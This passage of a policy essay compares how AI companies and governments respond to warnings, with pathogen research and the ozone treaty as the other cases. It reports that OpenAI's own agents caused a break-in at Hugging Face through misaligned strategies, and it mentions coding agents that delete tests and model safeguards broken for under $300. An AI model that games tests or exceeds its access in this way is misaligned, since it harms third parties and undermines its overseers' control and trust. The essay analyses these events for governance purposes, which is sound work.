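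Other assumptions fit less well. The model assumes a race with one finishing line, but several companies now sell comparable AI systems, and the runner-up can make a fortune. This should lower e, and the table shows how much that can help. The effect might not last. A small lead could become decisive if AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, which Amodei thinks they have begun to do since the summer of 2026.

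The model also represents every precaution as slowing development. Someone in the LessWrong discussion objected that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful at all. That objection seems right for coding agents that delete tests, but much less so for failures that customers never see.

A company's incentive to be careful depends partly on who would suffer from an accident. In the model of *To regulate or not* (2019), the careless developer bears the risk alone, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. This fits a product that embarrasses its maker. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and his co-authors instead assume a disaster hits every firm equally, which is closer to the case of an AI that escapes everyone's control. Making a shared disaster worse may not make companies more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic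 Risk* (2025) models a race in which rivals press on however large the catastrophe is. The intuition is that a company gains little by holding back if a competitor is about to take the same risk.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that racing often isn't in the racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race as well. If so, a company that understood its position would slow down without being told to. The percentages in the table are not forecasts, but the model does predict that companies' promises will weaken when their rivals don't match them, and we can test that against the companies' record.

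### Promises and grades

The main voluntary promises are the companies' safety frameworks, in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safety measures. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some made pausing depend on what competitors did. This comes very close to being evidence that competition forces companies to cut safety. A company might reasonably answer that a pause achieves nothing if a less careful rival takes the lead, but that is a reason for a rule that binds the rival too.

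The frameworks have improved in other ways. Google DeepMind's now covers misalignment and models that the company uses only internally, and OpenAI now tests for a broader range of dangers. It is hard to say how much of this was voluntary, because several companies updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The US government also prompted some of their caution about releases. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, and the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

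The July 2026 index is the most recent independent assessment of what the companies do. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top scores as 2.66 for Anthropic (a C+), 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute's two-page summary shows that no company got above a D+ for existential safety, meaning preparation for the most extreme dangers, and six of the nine got an F.

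The graders weren't neutral. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for a pause in 2023, and its seven reviewers included Russell and Krueger, who both want governments to act now. But some of the findings don't depend on how the reviewers graded. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it isn't clear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover the break-in or anything the companies did afterwards.

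Tests of the models show similar gaps. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of two leading models held, while those of two others were broken for less than $300 each. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) describes a newer tracker in which models with downloadable weights behaved worst as agents. These gaps matter because a good average across developers offers little reassurance if the danger comes from the least careful one.

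Companies don't publish totals for their spending on safety research, so it is difficult to compare with public spending, but a few figures give a sense of scale. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, for all of the 2024 budget year. If OpenAI's 20% surcharge applied to $1 billion of training, it would come to $200 million, more than Britain put into its taskforce in 2023.

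Companies probably have most of the money for safety work, which strengthens the case for leaving safety to them. But monitoring a model is different from finding out why it misbehaves, and a company can withdraw its funding. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on superintelligence alignment, but it dissolved the team less than a year later.

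### Asking for permission to slow down

Amodei wanted government help well before he asked for an antitrust waiver. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. The essay behind that call, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

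In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take the first step by itself, but Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second would need government support because it is "legally challenging".

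Altman replied two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The four subscribers who sued on 18 September want triple damages and an injunction, Stan reports. In their complaint, they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent.

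The suit may fail, but it isn't frivolous. In the race model, the two teams escape the bad outcome by agreeing not to cut safety, and agreements between competitors to hold back are suspect under antitrust law. Good motives may not help much. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. One company can lawfully slow down, and rivals can probably share some safety findings, without agreeing on how fast to go, so Altman and Amodei may both have been right. An agreement about speed needs the state, if only to permit it.

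Critics suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The leading company has the least to lose if everybody slows down together. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's support for Leading the Future also hurts the industry's credibility. He was among the backers of this political fund, which started with more than $100 million and aimed to discourage AI regulation.

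Some employees no longer believe they can fix things from inside. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which is the opposite of Shlegeris's advice. If safety-minded employees follow Bengio, the not-needed view loses the people it depends on, whether or not he is right.

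### Warnings that work through companies

Soares assumed that warning shots work by getting governments to act. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, was among those who replied in 2022 that they might work through AI companies. On this view, a scare would show that the risk is real, draw more people into alignment research, and make it easier for safety advocates to get particular techniques adopted. Things might then turn out all right even if governments failed to act on any warning.

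OpenAI's conduct after July 2026 gives this reply some support. On 20 July the company traced the break-in to its own agents. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.) It was also still holding back its largest planned run, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. The first of these changes came within four weeks, and few legislatures could have passed a binding rule in that time.

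OpenAI also seems to have corrected its reading of the event. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it acknowledges that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Its remedies reflect the later view. Besides system hardening, its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists more monitoring of models' reasoning, changes to alignment training and a more centralised response to incidents. These measures fit the larger danger better than the $50 billion power grid in the earlier example.

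It is less clear how much of this the warning caused. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it had another reason to act because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company then announced it would rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023. When a company rewrites its limits just as its models approach them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing outdated rules or removing limits that would constrain it. OpenAI did let two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it left some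 things undisclosed. Nobody outside OpenAI can make it keep the changes.

At least one rival took the warning seriously. Amodei gives the break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and says every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and a pause at OpenAI won't make the developers of those models careful.

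The warning also hasn't persuaded Amodei that companies can manage alone. In November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people in control. He wants the state to make other developers do things that Anthropic has started doing voluntarily, and that would hardly be necessary if the Race to the Top were enough.

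## COVID-19 and the control of dangerous pathogen research

Amodei's proposal will become law only if a legislature takes the warning as seriously as he did. Nate Soares argued that the pandemic had already shown how governments treat warnings, because they all got the same one, COVID-19, at about the same time. His post, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI.

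The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. One way to lower the risk of another is to stop laboratories from making germs more dangerous, and Soares thought this should be easier than controlling AI. Governments fund much of the work, so they could stop paying for it. He described the interests behind the research as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful", whereas AI companies and their investors expect to make fortunes. The danger from germs is also easier to understand, since everybody has just lived through a pandemic, while the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is less clear and more abstract. Yet he wrote that governments had done "approximately nothing". They kept paying for the dangerous research and neglected vaccines. He concluded that they would fail to control AI too, since that is harder.

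Soares also points his readers to what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure. Yudkowsky's example is a country that uses nine-digit numbers, stored in plain text, as the passwords to everybody's bank accounts and credit, an allusion to the US Social Security number. He argues that a country incompetent enough to do that won't fix the system after thieves steal a hundred million of the numbers, because a country able to fix it would never have set it up that way. In 2017 hackers took the personal information of 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, and lenders still ask for Social Security numbers. Schneier writes in *What Will It Take?* that he has waited decades for a cyber incident "big enough" to change things, and Equifax is one of several that he thought might do it.

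A glaring failure by a government seems to be evidence of incompetence, which usually lasts longer than the shock. But governments sometimes improve after failing. South Korea handled an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, badly in 2015. It then changed its rules so that officials could approve new tests in an emergency, and in February 2020 it had a COVID test in use while the United States was still struggling to make one that worked.

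### Rules on gain-of-function research

Soares wanted to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an infectious agent or toxin so that it causes disease more readily, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, they do this to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare other countermeasures. The best-known case dates from 2011, when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said the work showed which mutations to watch for in wild birds, while critics said it had created the kind of virus that people feared.

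In October 2014, after that uproar and a run of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports that in December 2017 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, replaced the pause with an extra layer of review. US rules were therefore looser when the pandemic began than they had been five years earlier.

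For a long time the pandemic changed the control of dangerous pathogen research very little. One person who replied to Soares mentions a 2021 Senate bill that would have made the old pause permanent and cut off federal money to any institution that did the research, but the bill stalled. In December 2022, two months after Soares's post, Congress passed a law directing the White House to keep its policies on such research under review.

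The White House issued the first substantial new rules on risky pathogen research in May 2024. COVID-19 and concerns about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan prompted them, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The rules required special review for more experiments than before, but fewer than an earlier proposal would have. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had criticised the government's policy for years, gave them an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky experiments.

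Those rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace them. It directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave the White House 120 days to write a new policy. In June, according to a summary from the University of Maine, the NIH said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, although it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

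The White House missed its September 2025 deadline for the policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH until it let him go in August, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason to miss it. The policy appeared on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is much stricter than any policy before it. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines or detection, widening the range of hosts it infects, and bringing back an extinct one. Researchers must certify in writing that their projects don't fall under the ban. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose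 its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of this research.

How much research the ban will stop depends on an unclear distinction. Research with a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes gets no money, but research that "could potentially" lead to one may go ahead if a new review body decides that it falls outside the ban. Lipsitch thinks the policy could in practice be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the policy would hamper the country's response to future outbreaks. The policy also gives agencies two different deadlines for explaining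 the details, 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which means mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the suspended projects stay suspended until the guidance and the review body are ready.

The ban also applies only where there is federal funding. A private laboratory that takes none can continue the research, and the policy only "strongly" encourages it to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation.

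The government's new rules on synthetic DNA have the same gap. Laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could order the pieces of a dangerous virus. On 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline, the White House told laboratories with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders and check their customers. The rules take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Responsible suppliers have had to compete with firms that skip it, which is a small-scale version of the race in Armstrong's model. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. Bills exist in both chambers of Congress, but neither has passed.

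### The Pandemic Agreement and money for the next pandemic

International coordination has been even slower. On 20 May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It isn't in force, because no country can sign it until the members finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous outbreaks and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

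Negotiators missed their first deadline of May 2026 for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (Medicines Law & Policy, *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations*). In September, one of the agreement's architects warned them against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). By November, they were aiming to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). After that, 60 countries still have to ratify the agreement, and the United States won't be among them unless it rejoins WHO, which it left in January 2026.

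The agreement contains some real commitments. Think Global Health singles out a duty to work towards making medical products in more places, which no earlier treaty had imposed. But the agreement doesn't ban gain-of-function research, so even a complete success in May 2027 would not address Soares's main complaint.

Later events also support his complaint about vaccines. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years so that the country could develop and produce vaccines for a new disease within months. That was about 3% of what Congress had spent on a single relief act the year before, but Congress never provided anything close to it. A $5 billion programme for better COVID vaccines followed in 2023. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. The mRNA method had produced the first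 COVID vaccines so quickly.

"Approximately nothing" was therefore a harsh but fair description in October 2022. It is no longer true of the United States, which has suspended and then banned federal funding for the research Soares worried about. It is still nearly true of the world, because no treaty restricts gain-of-function research and the American policy can only encourage other countries to stop.

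The American ban is also weaker evidence against Soares's conclusion about AI than it seems. The US government controlled dangerous pathogen research by refusing to fund it. AI companies spend their own money and their investors', so the government can't stop a training run by withdrawing a grant. It does buy AI and can attach conditions to its contracts, but a frontier developer can survive without those contracts. To control AI, a government would have to pass laws that bind private companies, which Congress still hasn't done for pathogen research.

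### What governments did within weeks

The pandemic also supports the opposite lesson, that governments can act quickly and on a large scale. WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Within about a month, governments had told or asked roughly half of humanity to stay at home. On 27 March Trump signed the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2.2 trillion, which the Senate had passed by 96 votes to none. In January, few people would have believed that a divided Congress would do this by the end of March.

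Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced on 15 May, is the example that people most often hold up as a success. Vaccine makers normally finish one stage of trials before they pay for the next, and they put off large-scale manufacturing until the end, because most vaccines fail. Warp Speed paid several companies to do these things at the same time and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anybody knew whether they would work. If a vaccine failed, the taxpayer would bear most of the loss. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. The previous record was about four years, for mumps. (Pfizer, which made that first vaccine with BioNTech, took the government's advance order but not its development money.)

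Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to respond to AI much as it had to COVID-19 in 2020. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that it would appear to pay little attention until the power of AI became impossible to ignore, and then act with enormous force. He expected some kind of government project to build superintelligence to be under way by 2027 or 2028.

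Soares and Aschenbrenner are both describing real events, but they have different measures in mind. Counting from 11 March 2020 makes the pattern plain:

| Measure | Date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| CARES Act | 27 March 2020 | 16 days |
| Operation Warp Speed begins | 15 May 2020 | 2 months |
| First vaccine authorised in the US | 11 December 2020 | 9 months |
| US review policy for risky pathogen research | 6 May 2024 | 4 years 2 months |
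| US order suspending funding for that research | 5 May 2025 | 5 years 2 months |
| US policy banning that funding | 28 July 2026 | 6 years 4 months |
| US policy on DNA screening | 5 November 2026 | Nearly 6 years 8 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement in force | May 2027 at the earliest | More than 7 years |

In the first year, governments acted against the pandemic they already had. Measures to prevent another took more than four years, and several are still incomplete. An adequate response has to reduce the larger danger of future pandemics, so the fast measures in the table are weaker evidence for optimism than their number suggests. Warp Speed is a partial exception because it proved a method that could also speed up vaccines for the next disease, though the cancellations of 2025 reduced that benefit.

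Lockdowns are harder for a pessimist to explain. Soares's argument relies on governments being unwilling to stand up to powerful economic interests, yet in the spring of 2020 they closed airlines, restaurants, factories and most of the shops in the rich world. A government that can do that can surely close a few data centres, but governments kept the shops closed because the death toll was rising every day. Once the first wave eased, most American states lifted their stay-at-home orders within about three months. An AI warning event might be over in an afternoon, leaving only people's memory of it to keep up the pressure. If the event instead kept getting worse, like a pandemic, governments might not have as much time to respond as they did with COVID.

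Aschenbrenner expects a frightened government to use its enormous force to build superintelligence, under better security and, he hopes, with a large enough lead to use some of it for safety. Whether or not that is wise, it is very far from what Soares wants. One reply to Soares's post similarly points out that physicists did convince Western governments that the atomic bomb was possible and terrifying, and the governments responded by building it as fast as they could.

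### How much one failure can prove

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the most popular reply to Soares. He called COVID "just one example" and said that governments can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the first is objectively harder. He wanted somebody to look for cases where governments had handled seemingly harder problems sanely, and suggested the Y2K computer bug and the ban on biological weapons. Others suggested the phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo thought this justified only a little optimism, perhaps a 10% hope that governments would behave sanely about AI.

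He and Soares disagree about whether governments have something like a general level of competence or a mix of unrelated strengths and weaknesses, and the strength of Soares's inference depends on the answer. Suppose someone begins with even odds that governments would respond adequately to an AI warning. If governments that would respond adequately would bungle pathogen research only one time in ten, and other governments would bungle it nine times in ten, then seeing them bungle it should cut the chance from 50% to 10%. If even the governments that would respond adequately to AI would bungle pathogen research six times in ten, and the others still nine times in ten, the chance falls only to 40%.

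The US government helped to make a new COVID vaccine in eleven months, yet it took six years over the technically far easier task of declining to fund a few dozen grants. Governments did well when the job was to spend money on something that nearly everybody wanted. Kaj Sotala, who also replied to Soares, recalled that the philosopher Anders Sandberg had once looked into bans and found that they come easily when hardly anybody wants the thing being banned. If that is right, gain-of-function research should have been among the easiest things to ban, and AI, which nearly everybody wants, should be among the hardest. The long delay over gain-of-function research would then count against governments more heavily than Kokotajlo allowed.

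AI could still be easier to control than pathogen research in one respect. A virologist can do dangerous work in an ordinary-looking lab on a modest budget, and the tuberculosis projects show how hard it is to write a definition that covers the right experiments. A frontier developer needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few countries can make. According to one reply to Soares, those few governments could therefore shape what everyone else does with AI, at least for a while, without worldwide agreement. This is also the best answer to Soares, who is puzzled by people who think AI safety needs only modest help from governments. It doesn't solve the political problem, because the countries that control the chips also profit most from AI.

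Some people expected governments to handle AI better because they would treat it as a matter of national security. In 2022, a commenter called LawrenceC thought that Washington already took AI more seriously than COVID for this reason, and that AI was less politicised. He was probably right that security gets a government's attention, but another commenter immediately objected that a government worried about China may decide to get to dangerous AI first. American pathogen policy gives a hint of how concern about rivals shapes regulation. Much of the 2026 policy concerns foreign research, and it forbids funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, even if the experiment is harmless. That makes sense if the worry is about helping a rival, but it doesn't address a risky experiment at a private laboratory in Massachusetts.

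Soares had some sympathy for the reply that advisers become more senior over time. On this view, people who care about extreme risks had begun working on pandemic policy only a few years before COVID, so governments had little reason to listen to them, but in twenty years they would be running things. Soares doubted that good advisers have much real influence, but said he would love a way to test this.

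Events since then are a rough test of this. Critics of gain-of-function research gained power in Washington because their side won the 2024 election, and the ban followed. Winning an election is quicker than waiting to become senior, but much less dependable. It also isn't clear that the critics produced the rule that the best-informed advisers would have written. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter controls for years, gave the milder 2024 policy a high grade and couldn't tell whether the stricter 2026 policy would work. Even after the president signed the order, the officials who had to write the policy missed their deadline by most of a year.

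Some people who replied to Soares also questioned whether anyone had seriously tried to get gain-of-function research banned. One suspected that effective altruists, whom Soares was advising, had put more hours into recruiting students than into seeking a ban. If so, COVID is weaker evidence of how governments respond to strong pressure. Many more people have been working on AI policy, which is a reason for hope. Eli Lifland thought in 2022 that AI safety advocates lacked good plans more than they lacked influence. He guessed that there was a 75% chance of at least one warning, a 50% chance that advocates would have a good plan for it and a 35% chance that they could get the plan carried out. He gave the plan only a 5% chance of turning a doomed future into a good one, for a combined probability of 0.66%. Most of his pessimism was about the difficulty of the problem, which better governments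 would only partly reduce.

### The disputed origin of the virus

Nobody has established where the virus came from. Many scientists think it passed to people from wild or farmed animals, and others suspect a laboratory in Wuhan. This matters to Soares's argument because a government that believed in an animal origin could say that COVID was no warning about laboratories. Fabian Schimpf replied to Soares that the official explanation was a natural outbreak, so banning gain-of-function research would have contradicted the government's own account.

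The dispute over the virus's origin is a reasonable but limited excuse. A careful observer didn't need to know the origin to see that a new virus could kill millions of people, or that some laboratories were trying to make viruses more contagious. Rob Bensinger, who then worked with Soares, added that governments had also neglected vaccine technology, which protects people wherever a virus comes from. The dispute can explain why governments didn't ban the research, but not why they didn't fund the vaccines.

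Another commenter predicted that strong technical evidence of a laboratory leak would bring significant action. The action came without such evidence, after voters elected a president whose White House declared in April 2025 that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. He signed the order on gain-of-function research less than three weeks later. So an unresolved dispute doesn't block a response forever, but it lets each party act on its own version of events. The next president may hold the other version, and could withdraw the 2026 policy without asking Congress because it is not a statute.

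Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected people to dismiss AI warnings too, by saying that the problem was one company's evil chief executive and had no bearing on AI in general. Bensinger thought AI would be the worse case, because going from a possible laboratory leak to a certain one is a smaller leap than going from a misbehaving chatbot to a superintelligence that wants to be rid of us.

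An AI incident should be easier to investigate than the origin of COVID. The COVID investigation stalled largely because China did not release the data that might have settled the question. After an AI incident, most of the evidence is in the developer's logs, and investigators could learn within weeks what the system did and sometimes why. They can do this only if the developer has kept the logs and has to hand them over, so a legislature would need to require both before the incident.

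## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals, which came up in the replies to Soares, is the clearest example of governments averting a global danger. The ozone layer is a region of the stratosphere, 15 to 30 km up, where ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The main threat to it was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used as coolants, as spray-can propellants and to make foam. Companies liked CFCs because they didn't burn, corrode metal or poison people.

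### Acting on a prediction

In June 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that the stability that made CFCs useful also made them a threat to the ozone layer. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out of the reaction unchanged. This was a prediction from laboratory chemistry and modelling, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone.

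The US government acted on it anyway. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that could reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer and endanger the public. In March 1978, three years and nine months after the prediction, federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all aerosol sprays, starting that October. After COVID-19 emerged, the government took slightly longer than that to issue a review policy for risky pathogen research, although the disease had killed millions of people by then.

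The aerosol ban is good evidence that governments can act without a disaster, and it supports the needed-now view. But sprays were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps, which were often cheaper, and many shoppers had already stopped buying CFC sprays. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning. The EPA suggested limiting those uses in 1980, but the Reagan administration did not pursue the idea, and by the mid-1980s growth in those uses had cancelled out most of the reduction from sprays.

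International talks also stalled. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban aerosols, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side was proposing roughly what it had already done at home. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore provided for research, cooperation and monitoring but contained no controls, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* recounts. The conference that adopted it also asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to arrange talks on a protocol with controls, if possible by 1987.

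### After the discovery of the hole

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted anything like it. Formal negotiations on controls began in December 1986, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), and countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, three years and seven months after the scientists reported the loss.

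Historians disagree about how much the hole influenced the negotiators. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, thought it had little effect. Nobody could yet explain the hole, so the delegates set it aside and worked from models of gradual, worldwide ozone loss. Proof that CFCs caused the hole came only in March 1988, six months after the signing. If Benedick is right, Montreal was an act of foresight and belongs with the aerosol ban as evidence for the needed-now view. Goodman and Bogart, in *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, credit the discovery with prompting the Reagan administration to intensify its discussions with industry and foreign counterparts. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole made precaution persuasive even though it was officially excluded from the negotiations.

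The dates suggest that both sides are partly right. The hole can't explain why the talks took place, because the Vienna conference had already asked for them. But governments that couldn't agree on restricting CFCs in spray cans in March 1985 agreed to halve their use of CFCs thirty months later, and a hole the size of a continent almost certainly had some influence on them. Industry had also changed its position in the meantime, so nobody can isolate the effect of the hole.

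The effect of the proof is much clearer. Benedick writes that governments moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty once they had it:

| Measure | Date | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on CFCs in most aerosols | March 1978 | A prediction |
| Vienna Convention, without controls | March 1985 | A prediction |
| Montreal Protocol: halve CFCs by 1999 | September 1987 | A hole, with its cause in dispute |
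| London revisions: end CFCs by 2000 | June 1990 | Proof that CFCs cause the hole |
| Copenhagen revisions: end CFCs by 1996 in rich countries | November 1992 | Proof that CFCs cause the hole |

The move from halving CFCs to ending them is the best evidence in this case for the view that governments would respond adequately after a warning. The ozone hole also hurt hardly anybody, which shows that a warning can lead governments to act even if it doesn't kill people.

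### Why countries could agree

Few companies made CFCs. Five firms produced them in the United States, including DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop making them if science showed a danger to health. But it disputed the science for years, and it wound down its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation began to look unlikely.

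In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits. It thought it could have substitutes in about five years, but at a much higher price, so customers would buy them only if the law restricted CFCs. The common account that DuPont already had a profitable substitute ready is therefore too simple. American producers also had reason to expect regulation, because an environmental group had sued the EPA under the 1977 statute and the agency had agreed to decide whether to impose further controls. If regulation was coming anyway, a treaty would at least bind European competitors too. The 1977 law, which Congress had passed on the basis of a prediction, thus helped to win the industry's support in 1986.

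Falkner (2005) considers business interests that favour regulation a key ingredient of effective environmental agreements, but businesses did not unanimously support this one. HuffPost, drawing on Benedick's book, lists Dow Chemical, a handful of European countries and factions in Reagan's inner circle among those who resisted. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes how American officials took sceptical industry representatives to a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, to persuade them that the threat was real. Even DuPont refused to stop producing CFCs when three senators reminded it of its old promise in early 1988, though it changed its mind within weeks, after the proof came out.

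Action also made economic sense for the United States. The EPA estimated that the Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. Cutting CFCs without a treaty would still have been worth more than $1 trillion to the country. The American government therefore had no reason to wait for others, and *The Battle of Montreal* (2019) counts it, along with UNEP, among the main parties responsible for the agreement.

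Other countries needed more encouragement. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them, so a country that stayed out would lose both customers and suppliers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined after that. The fund still operates, though with less money than experts advise. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports.

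The negotiators also expected to be wrong about some things, so they made the treaty easy to change. Its members review the science at least every four years. They can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the vote binds every member without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. In Kigali in 2016, the members adopted one for HFCs, substitutes for CFCs that don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

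### Results so far

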